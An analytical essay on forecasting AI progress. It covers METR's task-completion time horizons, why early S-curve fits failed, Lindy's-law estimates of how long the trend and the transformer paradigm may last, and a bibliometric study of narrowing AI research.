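The single S-curve failed almost at once. In December 2025, METR had already put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, above the curve's ceiling of 3 hours 20 minutes, though the paper's list of models stops in November. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes (METR, 2026), so the true value could still have been below the ceiling. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* on 20 February 2026, about two weeks after the paper appeared. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities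 (again)*, reports its horizon as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours that lies well above the ceiling.

People who expected exponential growth also guessed too low. In January, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on a report in The Information, the best models can now do tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons double every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the old exponential trend was too low by a factor of about two and the S-curve by a factor of about twelve.

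The two-part model takes longer to test because its predictions matched METR's trend until about July 2026. At one doubling every seven months, GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 would have grown to between six and seven hours by that date. The model's ceiling should be a little more than twice that, or around 15 hours, so the model has probably failed as well. Its account of base ability also looks doubtful, because OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since early 2026. Loss is an imperfect measure of base ability, but an S-curve past its turning point can't speed up again.

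### How far to trust the measurements

The recent horizons are much less exact than they look. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because the models could do nearly all its existing tasks. The November update added longer tasks, but Cotra had already pointed out that METR often has to estimate how long a person would need for a long task instead of timing someone doing it.

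The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results to include the uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is too little to make them fit a ceiling of 3 hours 20 minutes. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, though it might change more if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, a bias ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

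Equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks of 30 minutes. Beyond that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A line that looks straight when plotted in human time would bend if plotted in units of difficulty, so a turning point that a forecaster sees on the chart may partly reflect the choice of units.

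The horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. The November update included tasks that need judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did much worse on them. In one task, models designed new tests for AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Naam's comparison with real work at OpenAI shows the same weakness. For September 2026, extrapolated scores give a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, 133 times OpenAI's own figure of about 12 minutes. Real work includes tasks that nobody could finish, which lowers OpenAI's figure, but the gap is too large to ignore. The S-curve's failure is therefore good evidence about software tasks with checkable answers, but much weaker evidence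 about other work.

### Why early data fit almost any ceiling

Ge and colleagues were not just unlucky. An S-curve that starts at 1 and rises towards a ceiling K follows

y = K / (1 + (K − 1)e^(−rt))

where r is the growth rate and t is time. The table compares two such curves that have the same r but ceilings of 100 and 1,000. The first column is how far a pure exponential would have risen by the same date.

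| Pure exponential | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 50 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 909 |

After a tenfold exponential rise, the two curves differ by only 8%, although one ceiling is ten times as high as the other. METR's horizon estimates have usually been uncertain by a factor of about two in each direction. Even in the third row, where the lower curve has reached its turning point and the higher one is still below a tenth of its ceiling, the curves differ by less than a factor of two. A series of measurements would narrow the range somewhat, but a forecaster with data this noisy could hardly tell the curves apart until the lower one had begun to flatten.

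METR had fitted an S-curve in 2025 and found a turning point far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve with a few more models included, minimised a different measure of error, and found a turning point in the past. METR now says that when the data cover only the left side of the curve, small differences in them can produce "wildly different asymptotes", meaning ceilings.

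A change in the growth rate is a better sign. On an S-curve, the growth rate falls steadily as the curve rises, and by the turning point it is half its starting value. The doubling time should therefore have lengthened well before June 2025, but it shortened from about seven months to under four. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before also suggests faster growth. This is strong evidence against a single S-curve that was close to its turning point in 2025. It can't rule out an abrupt stop, for example if investors withdrew, because growth wouldn't have to slow beforehand.

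### Lindy's law

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, responded to the S-curve paper in May 2026. Alexander accepts that every exponential must end, but argues that this doesn't help anyone say when. His examples of forecasters who called the end too early include official energy forecasters, who kept predicting that the growth of solar power would level off. These examples prove little by themselves, since Alexander picked them because the forecasters were wrong. His main argument is that, without a good model of the process, forecasters should use *Lindy's law*, a rule of thumb that a thing will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far.

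The rule follows from one assumption. Suppose a trend will last T years in total, and somebody looks at it at a random moment, when t years have passed. The fraction t/T is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. For the trend to last at least s more years, T must be at least t + s, so the fraction must be no more than t/(t + s). The chance of that is

P(lasting s more years after t) = t / (t + s)

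Alexander dates the present trend from 2019, which makes t seven years. The chance of at least seven more years is 7/14, or one half. The chance of at least two more is 7/9, so the chance that the trend ends sooner is about 22%. Alexander says the trend should last another seven years "on average", but seven is the median. The mean is infinite because the formula gives so much weight to very long durations.

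The start date makes a large difference. If the trend began with AlexNet in 2012, the chance of its ending within two years falls to 13%. If it began in 2024, when reasoning models appeared and progress on METR's tasks sped up, the chance rises to 50%. The rule can't determine which date is right, because that depends on what counts as the same trend. "AI keeps improving" is a much older trend than "horizons double every four months", so under the rule it is likely to last longer.

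The rule also assumes that we are observing the trend at a random moment, which is questionable. People debate how long a trend will last when it is spectacular or when somebody thinks it is ending, and neither is a random moment. The rule also fails when we know how long such things usually last. For example, it gives a 90-year-old an even chance of reaching 180. For AI, we know something about the cost of chips and the supply of power and data, and an estimate based on those should count for more than the rule. Alexander agrees, and offers the rule to people who distrust such models. For them it is a fair answer to the claim that progress must be about to stop, but it also implies a one in five chance that progress will stop within two years, so it offers little reassurance to anyone who has planned for the trend to continue.

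### When will a successor arrive?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander applied the same rule to the argument that large language models (LLMs) can never become AGI, so AGI must be far away. He granted the premise for the sake of argument and asked how long a replacement would take. The transformer is nine years old. Under the rule, the chance that a wait that has already lasted nine years will last at least s more is 9/(9 + s). When s is three, that is 75%, which leaves a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years.

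Alexander lists several landmarks on the way to today's LLMs, and the formula gives a different answer for each:

| Latest advance of this size | Age in 2026 | Chance of another within 3 years | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 years | 5% | 2085 |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 16% | 2042 |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 25% | 2035 |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) | 4 years | 43% | 2030 |
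| Long chains of thought (2024) | 2 years | 60% | 2028 |

It is reasonable to expect larger advances to take longer, but the forecast then depends almost entirely on how large an advance someone thinks is needed. The table is also biased towards optimism about small advances, because people remember minor landmarks from 2024 but have forgotten those from 1974.

The rule is poor at timing particular events. If a forecaster had applied it every year from 1967 to 2010, the forecasts made up to 1988 would have been too short and the later ones too long. The assumptions that give a 25% chance of a successor within three years also give a 31% chance that none will arrive within twenty. Alexander's conclusion is modest enough to hold despite this. Someone who believes that AGI needs an advance as large as the transformer still shouldn't treat it as safely distant, because a one in four chance by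 2029 is a lot. But that person could also reasonably think that the wait is more likely than not to be longer than eight years.

Alexander expects a shorter wait than the rule suggests, because AI has far more researchers than before and will soon have AI systems doing research too. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but most of that time went into building larger models, and the companies already have the computers to do this quickly with a new design. If scaling stops working, Alexander expects only "a few months of confusion" while laboratories try out proposals they already have. That is much shorter than the rule's median of nine years, and it depends on a good successor already being among those proposals. Old ideas have sometimes restarted progress in a field, as neural networks did in speech recognition, but chipmakers had several candidates to replace optical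 lithography and still waited decades.

### LeCun and Marcus

Two of the best-known critics of LLMs disagree about how much the field needs to change. Yann LeCun, who helped to invent deep learning, thinks the first AGI may well use deep learning but won't be an LLM. He prefers systems that learn to predict how the world changes, from video for instance, over ones that predict the next word. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks deep learning will have to be combined with something else, and has long argued for the explicit symbols and rules of older AI. In Alexander's terms, LeCun's approach requires a successor to the transformer, while Marcus's requires an advance about as large as deep learning. The rule gives LeCun's advance a 25% chance of arriving within three years, and Marcus's the same chance within about five.

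These figures can't show whether either of them has the right replacement. The rule gives the odds that some advance of a certain size will happen, and the next one may be something neither has proposed. Their views also don't imply a low ceiling for LLMs on ordinary tasks. LeCun could be right about AGI even if LLMs go on to do month-long software projects.

The weak results on METR's judgement tasks are what one would expect if LeCun or Marcus were right. A less drastic explanation is that reinforcement learning works best on tasks with checkable answers, and nobody knows for months or years whether a choice of research direction was good. If that is the reason, a better training signal might be enough to improve the results. The case for a different approach would be much stronger if scores on judgement tasks stayed flat while horizons on checkable tasks grew another tenfold.

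### Does success narrow the search?

Alexander's confidence in a quick successor depends partly on the number of researchers. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, argue that having many researchers helps little if they are all looking in the same place. They took the ten most distinctive keywords from the abstract of each of 7.2 million computer-science papers published from 1990 to 2025. They measured how concentrated keyword use was with a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every keyword is equally common and close to 1 if a few dominate. The coefficient stayed near 0.26 for decades, even after AlexNet, then rose to 0.33 in the eight years after the transformer appeared. AI's share of computer-science papers grew from 40% to over 55% in the same period.

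They also followed researchers who changed subfield, and found that 54% of the 918,862 moves ended in AI. The study has only three subfields (AI, systems and theory), so up to 46% of the moves could have been out of AI, which would offset most of the inflow. Peer reviewers' average confidence in their own judgements fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale between 2017 and 2025, which could make it harder for them to recognise an unusual idea that deserves support.

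The paper's boldest claim is that each breakthrough uses up ideas faster than the last. Lu and colleagues count a noun as an active idea if it appears in at least ten papers a year for two years running, and as dead after three years below that level. After AlexNet, and again after the transformer, the number of active ideas rose, levelled off, and then fell below what the fitted curve predicted. The fall was small after AlexNet and severe after the transformer. They see signs of another fall since LLMs arrived, but say they have too few years of data to be sure. Their method has the same weakness as the S-curve fitted to METR's horizons, because it estimates ceilings from short stretches of a curve.

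Nouns are also a crude measure of ideas. A researcher can propose a radical alternative to attention using the same terms as everyone else, and a field that standardizes its terms will seem to lose ideas. The study covers only published papers, so it misses what the leading companies are trying in private. And work outside the main paradigm can grow even as its share of the field shrinks. If its share fell from 20% to 10% while the field tripled in size, the amount of such work would still grow by half.

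The study dates the last three breakthroughs to 2012, 2017 and 2022, five years apart, and the sharp narrowing began only after the second, so it doesn't show that narrowing has delayed a breakthrough. It does give a good reason to doubt that a hundred times as many researchers will find a successor a hundred times as fast. Lu and colleagues think the beginnings of the next paradigm almost certainly exist somewhere already, but neither citation patterns nor reviewers' scores reliably show which line of research it will come from.
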